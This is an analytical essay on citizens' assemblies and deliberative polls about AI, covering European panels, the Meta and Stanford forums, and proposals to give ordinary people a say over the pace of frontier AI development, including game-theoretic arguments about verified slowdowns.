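The Belgian process took 137 days from the first letters to the ceremony, but members met in person on only six. Organisers also need time beforehand, often several months, to agree on a question, find money and hire facilitators. Most of the time an assembly takes therefore goes to administration, which organisers could shorten without giving members less time to think.

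### The lottery and its quotas

Sortition, or selection by lottery, normally has two stages. The organisers send letters to thousands of random addresses, then draw the members from the people who volunteer. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 offered to give up four days. They drew 40 members from those 177. In Belgium, 16,200 letters brought 1,170 volunteers for 60 places.

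The second draw is random, but the panel must meet quotas. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin. Its quotas might require 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, with 30 to 36 of the panel holding a college degree. A computer finds a group that meets every quota while making volunteers' chances of selection as fair as possible.

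Some members then drop out. Assos and colleagues studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, racial minorities, and people with little education or insecure housing were more likely to leave. Organisers therefore choose alternates, but they have to do so before they know who will leave. A panel of 40 has 2⁴⁰ possible combinations of dropouts, about a trillion, which is too many to check. The team's program estimates each member's chance of leaving from past assemblies, simulates a manageable number of these combinations, and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on data from real assemblies, this kept panels closer to their quotas with fewer alternates than the usual rules of thumb.

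Generous treatment also helps people take part. The Belgian organisers paid each member 320 euros, arranged childcare, and offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away. They had sent half their invitations to people in less favourable circumstances, who volunteer less often. All 60 members came to the first weekend, and only three left before the end.

### What 40 people can show

If an assembly were a simple random sample, one could calculate how far its votes might differ from the public's. The 95% margin of error is

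m = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who vote yes and n is the number of members. It is widest when opinion divides evenly. With p at 50%, 40 members give a margin of 15.5 percentage points and 450 members, roughly the size of an online assembly held in Taiwan in 2024, give one of 4.6. So if 24 of 40 members support a licence for frontier developers, the level of support in the population could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The vote doesn't even establish that a majority is in favour.

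Quotas do little to narrow this margin. Suppose half the population has a degree, and 70% of graduates but only 30% of non-graduates want the licence. An assembly with exactly 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates would still have a margin of 14.2 points, because people with the same education disagree with one another. Quotas mainly control who takes part. In a simple random draw of 40, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have no members about 13% of the time. A quota can guarantee the group at least one member, who can tell the others about a problem they might never have thought of.

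For this reason organisers put more weight on the members' reasons than on their vote shares. An official learns little about the country from reading that 57 of 60 people approved a sentence, but the quality of a reason doesn't depend on how many people hold it. The Belgian panel made a serious argument that the EU should treat deepfakes as a high risk, because voters who cannot trust any image cannot make informed choices. Its argument about military AI was much weaker. The panel wrote that these systems, unlike humans, "are rational and insensitive to emotions" and might therefore choose to stay out of a conflict, but a system can be free of emotion and still misjudge a threat. Readers can evaluate both arguments because the panel published its reasons as well as its votes.

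### What four assemblies said about AI

The smallest of the four was the British People's Panel on AI, which the campaign group Connected by Data organised in the week of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its 11 members went to public events held alongside the summit and then gave their verdict. The Irish jury dealt only with health care. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, a platform for patient organisations, scientists and industry convened the jury.

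| Assembly | Members | Dates | Result | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British People's Panel on AI | 11 | One week, October to November 2023 | A short list of recommendations | A global body to govern AI, with citizens on it, and help for workers |
| Belgian citizen panel | 60 | Three weekends, February to April 2024 | 9 key messages | Public information, European investment, action on deepfakes, human involvement throughout important decisions |
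| Irish jury on AI in health care | 24 | September to December 2024 | 25 recommendations | A statutory regulator, a separate commissioner, and plans for when AI systems fail |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland | 40 | Four days, November 2025 | 20 proposals | A federal AI office, retraining, a label for human-made work, a levy on providers whose AI destroys jobs |

Members in different countries reached some of the same conclusions. The Irish jury said that AI in health care should work alongside humans and never replace them, and the Belgians said much the same about work. The Swiss summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI systems making decisions by themselves. All four groups accepted that people would use AI and tried to set terms for its use.

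None of the assemblies gave a considered answer on superintelligence. The Belgian assembly came closest when it asked the EU to lead negotiations on global agreements, but it wanted these to cover ethics, the climate and social justice. The British panel met alongside a summit on the most capable models, but its main recommendations set no conditions for building more capable ones.

The Swiss omission is the most surprising, because 63% of the 734 people surveyed before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 40% put preventing uncontrolled AI among their top two priorities for Swiss policy. Yet none of the 20 proposals directly addresses uncontrolled AI. The members may have thought that a small country could do little about models built in California or China.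 They may also have focused on other subjects because of the programme. The opening talk covered how AI works, what resources it needs and what Switzerland was doing, and the politicians who followed spoke about digital sovereignty and data security.

The Swiss and Belgian members were clearer about pace. The preamble to the Swiss proposals describes AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and calls for the authorities to act without delay. The Belgian panel told the EU to make decisions faster and to bring in experts without setting up slow committees. It also wanted Europe to keep developing AI quickly, and it worried that global agreements might hold Europe back. After days of deliberation, both groups wanted quicker political decisions, but neither asked for a general slowdown of the technology, although most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.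 However, nobody had asked either group to choose between slower technology and faster rules.

### Whether deliberation changes views on AI

The forecasters who argued about extinction for eight weeks in 2023 hardly changed their estimates. Ordinary people discussing everyday AI have changed their views more. The best evidence comes from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose director, James Fishkin, developed the Deliberative Poll. In such a poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and answers the same questionnaire again. The poll records individual opinions rather than joint recommendations. Stanford holds the discussions online, using software that runs the speaking queue and prompts people who have been silent, so it can include several hundred participants.

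Meta, the owner of Facebook, has sponsored several of these polls under the name "Community Forum". For the first one on generative AI, in October 2023, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,545 participants in four countries. The next, a year later, had nearly 900 participants in five countries (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). A third, in November 2025, brought together 319 Americans to discuss glasses with built-in AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compiled the share of participants in each of the three who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

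| Year | Country | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
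| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The share rose in every case, but this does not prove that deliberation made people like AI. In the 2023 forum, for example, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two questionnaires, since many tried one after accepting the invitation. Using it may have made some of them more positive about AI. A single forum also does little to settle public opinion. American participants who arrived in 2025 were 11.6 points less positive than those who arrived in 2023, a larger shift than either forum produced. Part of this gap may be because the two groups were different people and the forums had different subjects.

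A control group of people who answer both questionnaires without taking part helps to separate deliberation from other influences. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, had 1,108 controls for the 2023 forum. They calculated the effect of taking part as

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that a chatbot could respond to a user's emotional cues if the user knew about it. In Germany, the participants' average rating for this rose by about 0.4 points while the controls' fell by about 0.2. The estimated effect was therefore about 0.6 points, a third of which the researchers would have missed without the controls.

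This calculation covers 36 policy proposals in each country, but not the question about AI's positive impact. Of the 144 results, 30 were statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation probably changed some opinions. The evidence is weaker for the United States, where four of the 36 results were significant and chance would produce about two. The largest effect there was a fall in support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user.

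The control group is also an imperfect comparison. YouGov drew both groups from people who had said they were interested, but only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls answered the second questionnaire. People willing to spend a weekend talking about AI may also be more willing to change their minds about it. Subtracting the controls' change in opinion from the participants' would not correct for that difference.

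Other studies provide less evidence that taking part changed people's views. Stanford surveyed a control group twice for the 2025 forum on glasses, but the published report compares it with the participants only before the event. The Belgian organisers report that average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 and belief that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, but they mention no control group. Their panel still listed rising unemployment among the risks of AI. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, again without a comparison group.

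### More positive and more demanding

A more favourable view of AI did not mean that people wanted fewer rules. Among the Americans who discussed glasses, opposition to ones that start recording on their own rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for no rules on their use in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%.

Some changes that look like persuasion are undecided people forming a view, which is useful but different from changing a view they already had. The share who wanted governments to set the rules for public places rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, but the average rating hardly moved, and the share with no opinion fell from 10.6% to 3.2%.

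The participants also learned some things much better than others. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who knew what a hallucination is, meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact, rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. But only 13.4% knew afterwards what kind of data language models use, barely more than before. This matters little for deciding when smart glasses may record a stranger, but it would matter more for superintelligence, where the dispute is partly about how training shapes what a system will try to do.

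### Doubts about organisers, volunteers and results

An assembly's agenda shows what its sponsor wants to know. In November 2025 Stanford held a Deliberative Poll for six companies, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the forum would gather feedback on questions the industry was considering as it developed AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, which leaves out whether companies should build more capable agents at all. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, though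 safeguards such as approving each action before it became final made them more open.

Stanford's main reply is that outsiders check the material. Academics and groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology examined the briefing papers for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions. Meta also supports independent researchers who will evaluate data from its forums, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. These measures help guard against slanted information, and the hostile answers on self-recording glasses suggest that participants did not feel they had to please the sponsor. But checking the briefing papers for balance does not broaden a narrow question. In the forum on glasses, a fifth of the participants also agreed that the discussion software had sometimes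 tried to influence their group's opinions.

Organisers without a product to sell can also influence the result. EPFL hosted the Swiss assembly, one of its professors gave the main introduction to AI, and the members then asked for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and in the earlier survey 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members might well have made the same request if they had met in a town hall, but an organiser with no stake in the answer would remove the doubt about whether EPFL's role affected it.

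The Belgian organizers tried to avoid framing the discussion by letting members choose the themes and the questions for experts. But they left out how AI works, reasoning that the members' expertise was social and human. That choice makes sense for a discussion of jobs and schools, but it may also help explain why a doubtful claim about rational military machines remained after three weekends and an expert review.

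Self-selection is harder to correct. Swiss volunteers were more educated than the people who only answered the survey, and fewer of them were on the right. Quotas corrected the first difference and part of the second, but they cannot correct for a trait they don't include. Suppose 40% of a population likes AI, and those people are twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else, whatever their age or education. Then 57% of volunteers will like AI, and quotas for age and education will not change that share. The Swiss organisers had asked all 734 respondents how they felt about AI, so they could have added a quota for attitudes to AI, and future assemblies on AI could easily do so.

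The most common complaint is that little happens afterwards. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the company's forums as a complement to advice from experts and others, which leaves Meta free to ignore the forums. The Belgian members made follow-up one of their opening demands. They were also surprised by how little interest the media showed. The organisers invited journalists every weekend, but few came. The members' request on deepfakes came too late to affect the EU AI Act, because negotiators had already finished the text.

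This kind of mismatch can arise even when a forum examines a specific law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The state has since replaced that law. Some of the participants' reasons may be just as relevant to the new one, but someone has to apply them to it.

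Defenders of assemblies answer that unelected members should advise and elected politicians should decide. That is a good reason not to make recommendations binding, but governments should still respond to them. A government can promise in advance to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and explain each refusal. Ireland did something close to this for its Constitutional Convention, whose support for same-sex marriage led to a referendum in 2015. A later Irish assembly helped lead to the 2018 referendum on abortion. In both cases, parliament was expecting the assembly's recommendations, and voters made the final decision.

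### Ireland's proposed assembly on AI

Given this record, Ireland is a natural place for a national assembly on AI, and its parliamentary committee on AI has asked for one twice. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) lists an assembly on "Artificial Intelligence Digitalisation and Technology" among the 85 recommendations the committee made in December 2025. The committee wanted the assembly to give the public a say on AI policy and ethics.

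The committee repeated the recommendation in its second interim report, on June 9, 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that AI would transform every part of the economy and that earlier assemblies had created momentum for action. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs, and a finding that children as young as 13 worried about their prospects. Fine Gael, his party, is part of the government he was urging to act.

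A committee can only recommend an assembly. The government has to support the proposal, and both houses of parliament then normally pass a resolution setting the assembly's question and deadline. This does not appear to have happened yet. Ireland's last national assembly, on drug use, met from April to October 2023 and published its report the following January. On the same timetable, an assembly on AI that first met in April 2027 would report in January 2028. The subjects Geoghegan mentioned were jobs, education, health care, public services and online safety. Unless the resolution adds a question about superintelligence, the members could spend those months on AI without discussing it.

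## Proposals to give citizens a say over the pace of frontier AI

An assembly could also consider the pace of development itself. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, are well-known advocates of public participation. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), they call for a citizens' assembly on this question that would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of frontier developers and national governments.

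### A witness that both sides could believe

A citizens' assembly on AI could choose its members by worldwide lottery, as the Global Assembly did for the 2021 UN climate conference. Its organisers picked 100 locations at random, with populous areas more likely to be chosen, and local groups helped to recruit one member from each. If an AI assembly of 100 people reflected each country's share of the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Nearly four-fifths would live outside China and the United States, the two countries that lead AI development.

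The assembly would set the pace of frontier AI, but Landemore and Tang's main argument is about trust. They see the race between companies as linked to the race between the United States and China, because American companies and officials cite a possible Chinese victory to argue against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang think rivals would slow down together if each could see the others doing so. That requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could do some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival has little reason to trust their verdict. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be more credible. The natural division of labour would have the assembly choose the limit, technical inspectors measure what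 developers do, and the assembly tell the world whether the measurements show compliance.

### When trust is enough

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and settles for a hare only if he expects someone else to leave. Here the stag is AI that develops slowly enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

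Some invented payoffs show how the argument works. "Pacing" means keeping to an agreed slower rate, and the numbers are what one side gets.

| Its choice | If the other side paces | If the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the other side will pace, pacing is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure of its rival will race, even though it would prefer a joint slowdown to every other outcome.

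A witness can help by raising p, each government's confidence that the other is keeping its pace. Suppose p starts at 40%. A report that the rival is keeping its pace would raise p above two-thirds only if the report were more than three times as likely when the rival is pacing as when it is secretly racing. If a cheat could hide a data centre and fool the inspectors half the time, the report would be only twice as likely. Confidence would then rise only to 57%, and both sides would go on racing. An assembly's independence therefore cannot make up for weak inspections.

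The argument also depends on what racing alone is worth. If it is worth 5 instead of 3, pacing is better when

4p > 5p + 2(1 − p)

and no probability satisfies this. Racing now pays whatever the other side does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance no longer suffices, because a government that is certain its rival will pace still gains by racing. In between, trust has to be higher as the prize grows. At 3.5 it must exceed 80%, and at 4 even certainty only makes the two choices equal.

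Landemore and Tang argue that neither race is a simple prisoner's dilemma, because a lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". Whether they are right depends on how likely ruin is. If an uncontested lead is worth 5 when all goes well and nothing when AI escapes control, its average value falls below 4 once the chance of disaster exceeds 20%. With these payoffs, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study would see a prisoner's dilemma. The concerned group, whose final median estimate was 20%, would see a game on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

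Official reactions so far could come from governments that distrust their rivals or from governments that simply want to win, since both would reject a slowdown. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that David Sacks told American developers they were free to slow down by themselves, while China's foreign ministry warned that "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Governments' willingness to accept inspections at home would be a better test of their motives, since a country that mainly feared being cheated would have something to gain from inspections.

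A penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would turn this prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Repetition can also help. Suppose the two sides check on each other every quarter and race forever after the first breach. A side that cheats then gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later quarter, so each side does better by keeping the agreement if each quarter has a better than one-third chance of being followed by another. This fails if a single quarter's head start could decide the contest, as people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion fear.

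### Landemore's consultation in three stages

Supporters have been planning a permanent global citizens' assembly since at least 2024. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote that one was being set up but would start with climate change. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before her essay with Tang, Landemore described how people might build one for AI. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, followed by a global assembly, but doubts there is time to begin that way.

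She would therefore start with a consultation through the chatbots people already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each report roughly a billion monthly users, and the companies could ask those users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People from around the world would then discuss the draft with one another online. Over several years, national and local assemblies would take up the main issues, with referendums where possible. A global assembly convened by the UN could then ratify, change or replace the text.

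The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips and computing power. Such penalties could change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would work much better against a country that imports advanced chips than against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

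Landemore asks Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to put their companies' resources behind the plan, and asks governments to fund the national assemblies. She points out that the companies have already run smaller versions. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Landemore advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input. She says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

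This funding is in tension with the demand in September for an assembly independent of the developers. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta run the consultation that produces the first draft, they will influence the text that the assembly later revises. Landemore accepts that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared answers from 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She suggests breaking down the results by region and having several models debate the draft, so that outsiders can see where the models disagreed.

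ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are also unavailable in mainland China. The quickest stage would therefore leave out the public in one of the two countries that need to trust each other, unless Chinese companies, which Landemore invites to help, ran their own part of the consultation. She compares the gaps in participation to those in early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. That comparison is reassuring when people can amend the rules later, but much less so when the decision is whether to build something nobody could switch off.

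### A council that chooses constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026), who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, proposes a national body of 100 randomly selected Americans. They would decide which AI constitutions are acceptable for models that the federal government buys. Developers such as Anthropic write these constitutions to set out the values and priorities they train their models to follow.

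The members of this People's AI Constitution Council would serve for two years, after three months of briefings on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates. AI companies, universities, nonprofits and anyone with 100,000 electronic signatures could submit candidates. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would analyse the candidates and check how models trained on each one behave. It could reconvene the council if advances in AI made a chosen constitution inadequate. The next council could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

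Compliance would be voluntary, but a company that refused would lose federal contracts that required it. Frazier expects few developers to give up such lucrative business, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. The incentive may be weaker than he suggests. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum compared with the largest developers' sales. Frazier also leaves companies free to offer models trained to other standards, so a developer could sell the government one model that meets the standard and leave its other models unchanged.

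CAISI's role creates another difficulty, because a frontier developer can supply a model trained on its own constitution and a group of citizens with 100,000 signatures cannot. Unless someone trains a model for the citizens, the council would be comparing tested documents with untested ones, and cautious members would tend to choose the developers' texts.

The council would also have little influence over pace, because a constitution governs how a model behaves, not when the company may train the next one. It could affect pace indirectly, for example by requiring models to refuse AI research that no human supervises. Frazier sketches the scheme only briefly, and it would need either a willing president or a new law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the 2026 elections,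 but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, so Congress would probably have to attach such a scheme to a bill he needed to sign.

### The Citizens' Track and the UN

A coalition of about 30 organisations is working through the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Every government has an equal seat. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, its mandate is to discuss international cooperation and share good practice, so it cannot order anyone to slow down.

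The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue. Organisations and individuals chose to write in, so these figures describe people who already follow the subject.

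Davies and Colom argued in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* (October 2025) that the Dialogue should include ordinary citizens. Their idea became the Citizens' Track on AI, modelled partly on a citizens' track for climate policy that began at the 2025 UN climate conference. On the day the Dialogue opened, the campaign published a white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026). The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) summarises the plan. Communities would hold their own assemblies, international bodies would consult citizens, and a permanent "docking point" would carry questions and answers between the assemblies and those bodies.

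In Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the campaign asked the Dialogue to pick questions that need wider public deliberation and to invite assemblies around the world to report back in 2027. For example, a town in India and a suburb in Brazil might both discuss whether governments should agree to limit the pace of frontier AI development, and diplomats would receive both sets of reasons. However, the campaign is mainly about who takes part in governing AI, and the communities might choose to discuss schools or jobs instead.

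By autumn 2026 the campaign had collected more than 80 examples of public participation in AI and was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Citizens' Track on AI lists Connected by Data, the group behind the British People's Panel, as its interim secretariat. Decision-makers have been less involved than campaigners. Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* describes a meeting whose participants, including 70 people from civil society and 19 from governments, helped to design the track.

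In November the Dialogue's new co-chairs were still planning its second session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The campaign needs the co-chairs to create a formal place for citizens' recommendations. Before the first session, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) made a similar demand in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, calling for named people responsible for each area of work, a regular reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. Without these, they warned, the Dialogue could be widely attended but "generally ignored in substance".

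| Proposal | Power | Timetable | Funding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | Would set a pace and vouch for compliance, with no legal force in Landemore's August plan | In the August plan, a first draft within months and a global assembly after several years | Landemore has asked AI companies and governments to pay | Proposal |
| Frazier's council | Would choose the constitutions that models must follow to qualify for federal contracts | Three months of briefings, then two-year terms | Presumably the federal government | Sketch published in June |
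| Citizens' Track on AI | Would send recommendations to a UN forum that cannot make binding rules | First reports to the Dialogue in 2027, if the UN agrees | Partner organisations do the work, apparently without a UN budget | White paper published, toolkit in preparation |

### Whether ordinary people could judge the pace

Members of a citizens' body would know less about AI than the people they were trying to slow down. Supporters often respond by citing the review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that examined recombinant DNA research in 1976. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), the board included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, and it chose safeguards very similar to those scientists had recommended at Asilomar. Observer also credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry that later grew there, although having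 Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped.

The Cambridge board could build on precautions that scientists had already agreed on, while experts on advanced AI disagree about whether there is much danger. Twenty-two forecasters failed to settle that dispute in eight weeks, and a citizen board like Cambridge's, whose members included a nurse and a nun, could not settle it either.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends leaving technical diagnosis to specialists and asking assemblies about values and acceptable risk. It also suggests that an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they acted properly. For example, members could decide that no company may train a more capable model until two independent teams of evaluators agree that people can still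 shut down the current one. This would settle what happens when experts disagree without requiring members to know which expert is right.

Setting a speed is harder to divide this way. Whether a six-month delay is worthwhile depends on how much safety researchers would learn in that time, which is a technical question, and on how much it would harm patients and workers, which is partly a question of values. Members would need a range of forecasts from specialists, and whoever chose the specialists would influence the answer. In Frazier's scheme, AI experts in government and industry would write the briefings, so some of the companies whose texts are up for selection would help train the people who choose among those texts.

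### Nobody elected them

Choosing an assembly by lottery gives everyone a similar chance of selection, but voters cannot remove members who decide badly. In a global assembly of 100, each person would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of being drawn, so almost everyone on Earth would have to trust strangers. Supporters reply that nobody elected the heads of AI companies either. That is a good argument against letting companies set the pace, but not against leaving the decision to elected parliaments.

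Low confidence in existing institutions only slightly strengthens the case for a new one. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. The result might favour the evaluators, but it doesn't show how much people would trust a group of residents chosen by lot.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on sortition and deliberation, and names Landemore's work as an example. It recommends studying lasting publics instead, meaning the ones that shape how large numbers of people act together. Unlike a temporary assembly, which disbands after its final vote, a union or a party can still punish a government that later breaks its promises.

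The objection matters less for an advisory body, but an assembly that could set a binding pace would need a source of authority, such as a treaty, a law or a referendum. Landemore's plan includes referendums partly for this reason, but they would be difficult to hold in the countries whose consent matters most. The United States has no national referendum, and China's government would not risk an open vote on its own policy.

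### What governments do with the advice

Governments can also ask for advice and then disregard it. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is the best-known test because President Emmanuel Macron made an unusually strong promise to pass its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 residents chosen by lot drew up 149 proposals for cutting emissions fairly.

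Macron immediately rejected three of the proposals, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work. By the French news site Reporterre's count that spring, the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals unchanged, modified 37% and rejected the rest. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of sortition, claims that more than 60% were implemented in what appears to be the same case. Later laws may explain some of the difference, but much depends on whether a weakened proposal counts as a success.

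Partial uptake is often worthwhile for climate policy, because a partly adopted measure still cuts some emissions, but it could be useless for a slowdown in frontier AI. If a law exempted a single frontier developer, that company could race ahead while the others waited, and the others would soon demand an exemption too.

Governments tend to do less when they have made weaker promises. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines how the United States, Colombia and Australia asked the public for comments on AI.

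| Country | Subject | Time to comment | Comments | What the government did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Models with openly published weights | About five weeks | 326 | Published a report that did not show how comments had influenced it |
| Colombia, 2024 | A national AI roadmap | Nine days | 73 | Published the final version six days later, with the same structure and content as the draft |
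| Australia, 2023 | Safe and responsible AI | About nine weeks | 510 | Explained what it had heard and set up a temporary group of expert advisers |

Few respondents were ordinary members of the public. In Colombia, 42 of the 73 respondents were academics and only one counted as a private individual. The American officials asked 52 detailed sub-questions, and even committed respondents left most of them unanswered. Colombia's ministry told the researchers it had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones, but the researchers found no changes marked in the final text.

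Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which matched concerns to actions and named some of the submissions it was answering. But its advisory group lasted only until September 2024, and the government sought more expert advice rather than giving the public a continuing role. The wider public seems to expect little from consultations. The paper cites an OECD finding that only 32% of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions given in one.

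These were open calls for comment, so they do not show that governments would ignore an assembly. An assembly is harder to dismiss as a collection of lobbyists, and it produces joint recommendations that journalists can follow up. The French case suggests that even an assembly needs more than a president's promise. Frazier's design has an advantage because, once the procurement rule existed, the council's choice would take effect without another political decision. A parliament could do something similar for pace by passing a law that delays the next generation of models unless an assembly approves them or parliament overrides the assembly in a public vote.

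### Members who could not speak freely

The objection about authoritarian states is the most serious one for Landemore and Tang, because their argument depends on both Washington and Beijing believing the assembly. Seventeen of the 100 members would come from China. They could not safely contradict their government, which could also screen who took part. American officials would probably discount what they said. Leaving China out would avoid that problem, but Beijing would then have good reason to treat the assembly as another Western attempt to restrain China.

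It would help if members voted in secret and discussed the question in mixed groups, with no published record of who said what. These precautions would work less well against a government that can question members after they log off or threaten their families. They also would not get inspectors into Chinese data centres. The assembly could report only what inspectors had seen, so the Chinese and US governments would have to agree on inspections before it could vouch for either of them. If they did agree, a technical agency run jointly by governments, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, might be able to vouch for them without the assembly.

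An assembly could still be useful before any agreement with China. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits first, and residents of those countries could say how much of the American lead they would give up for these limits and what they would expect the companies to achieve in the extra time. The assembly would not need Chinese members or the Chinese government's trust, and politicians could start with one country.

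## Ways to make deliberation faster

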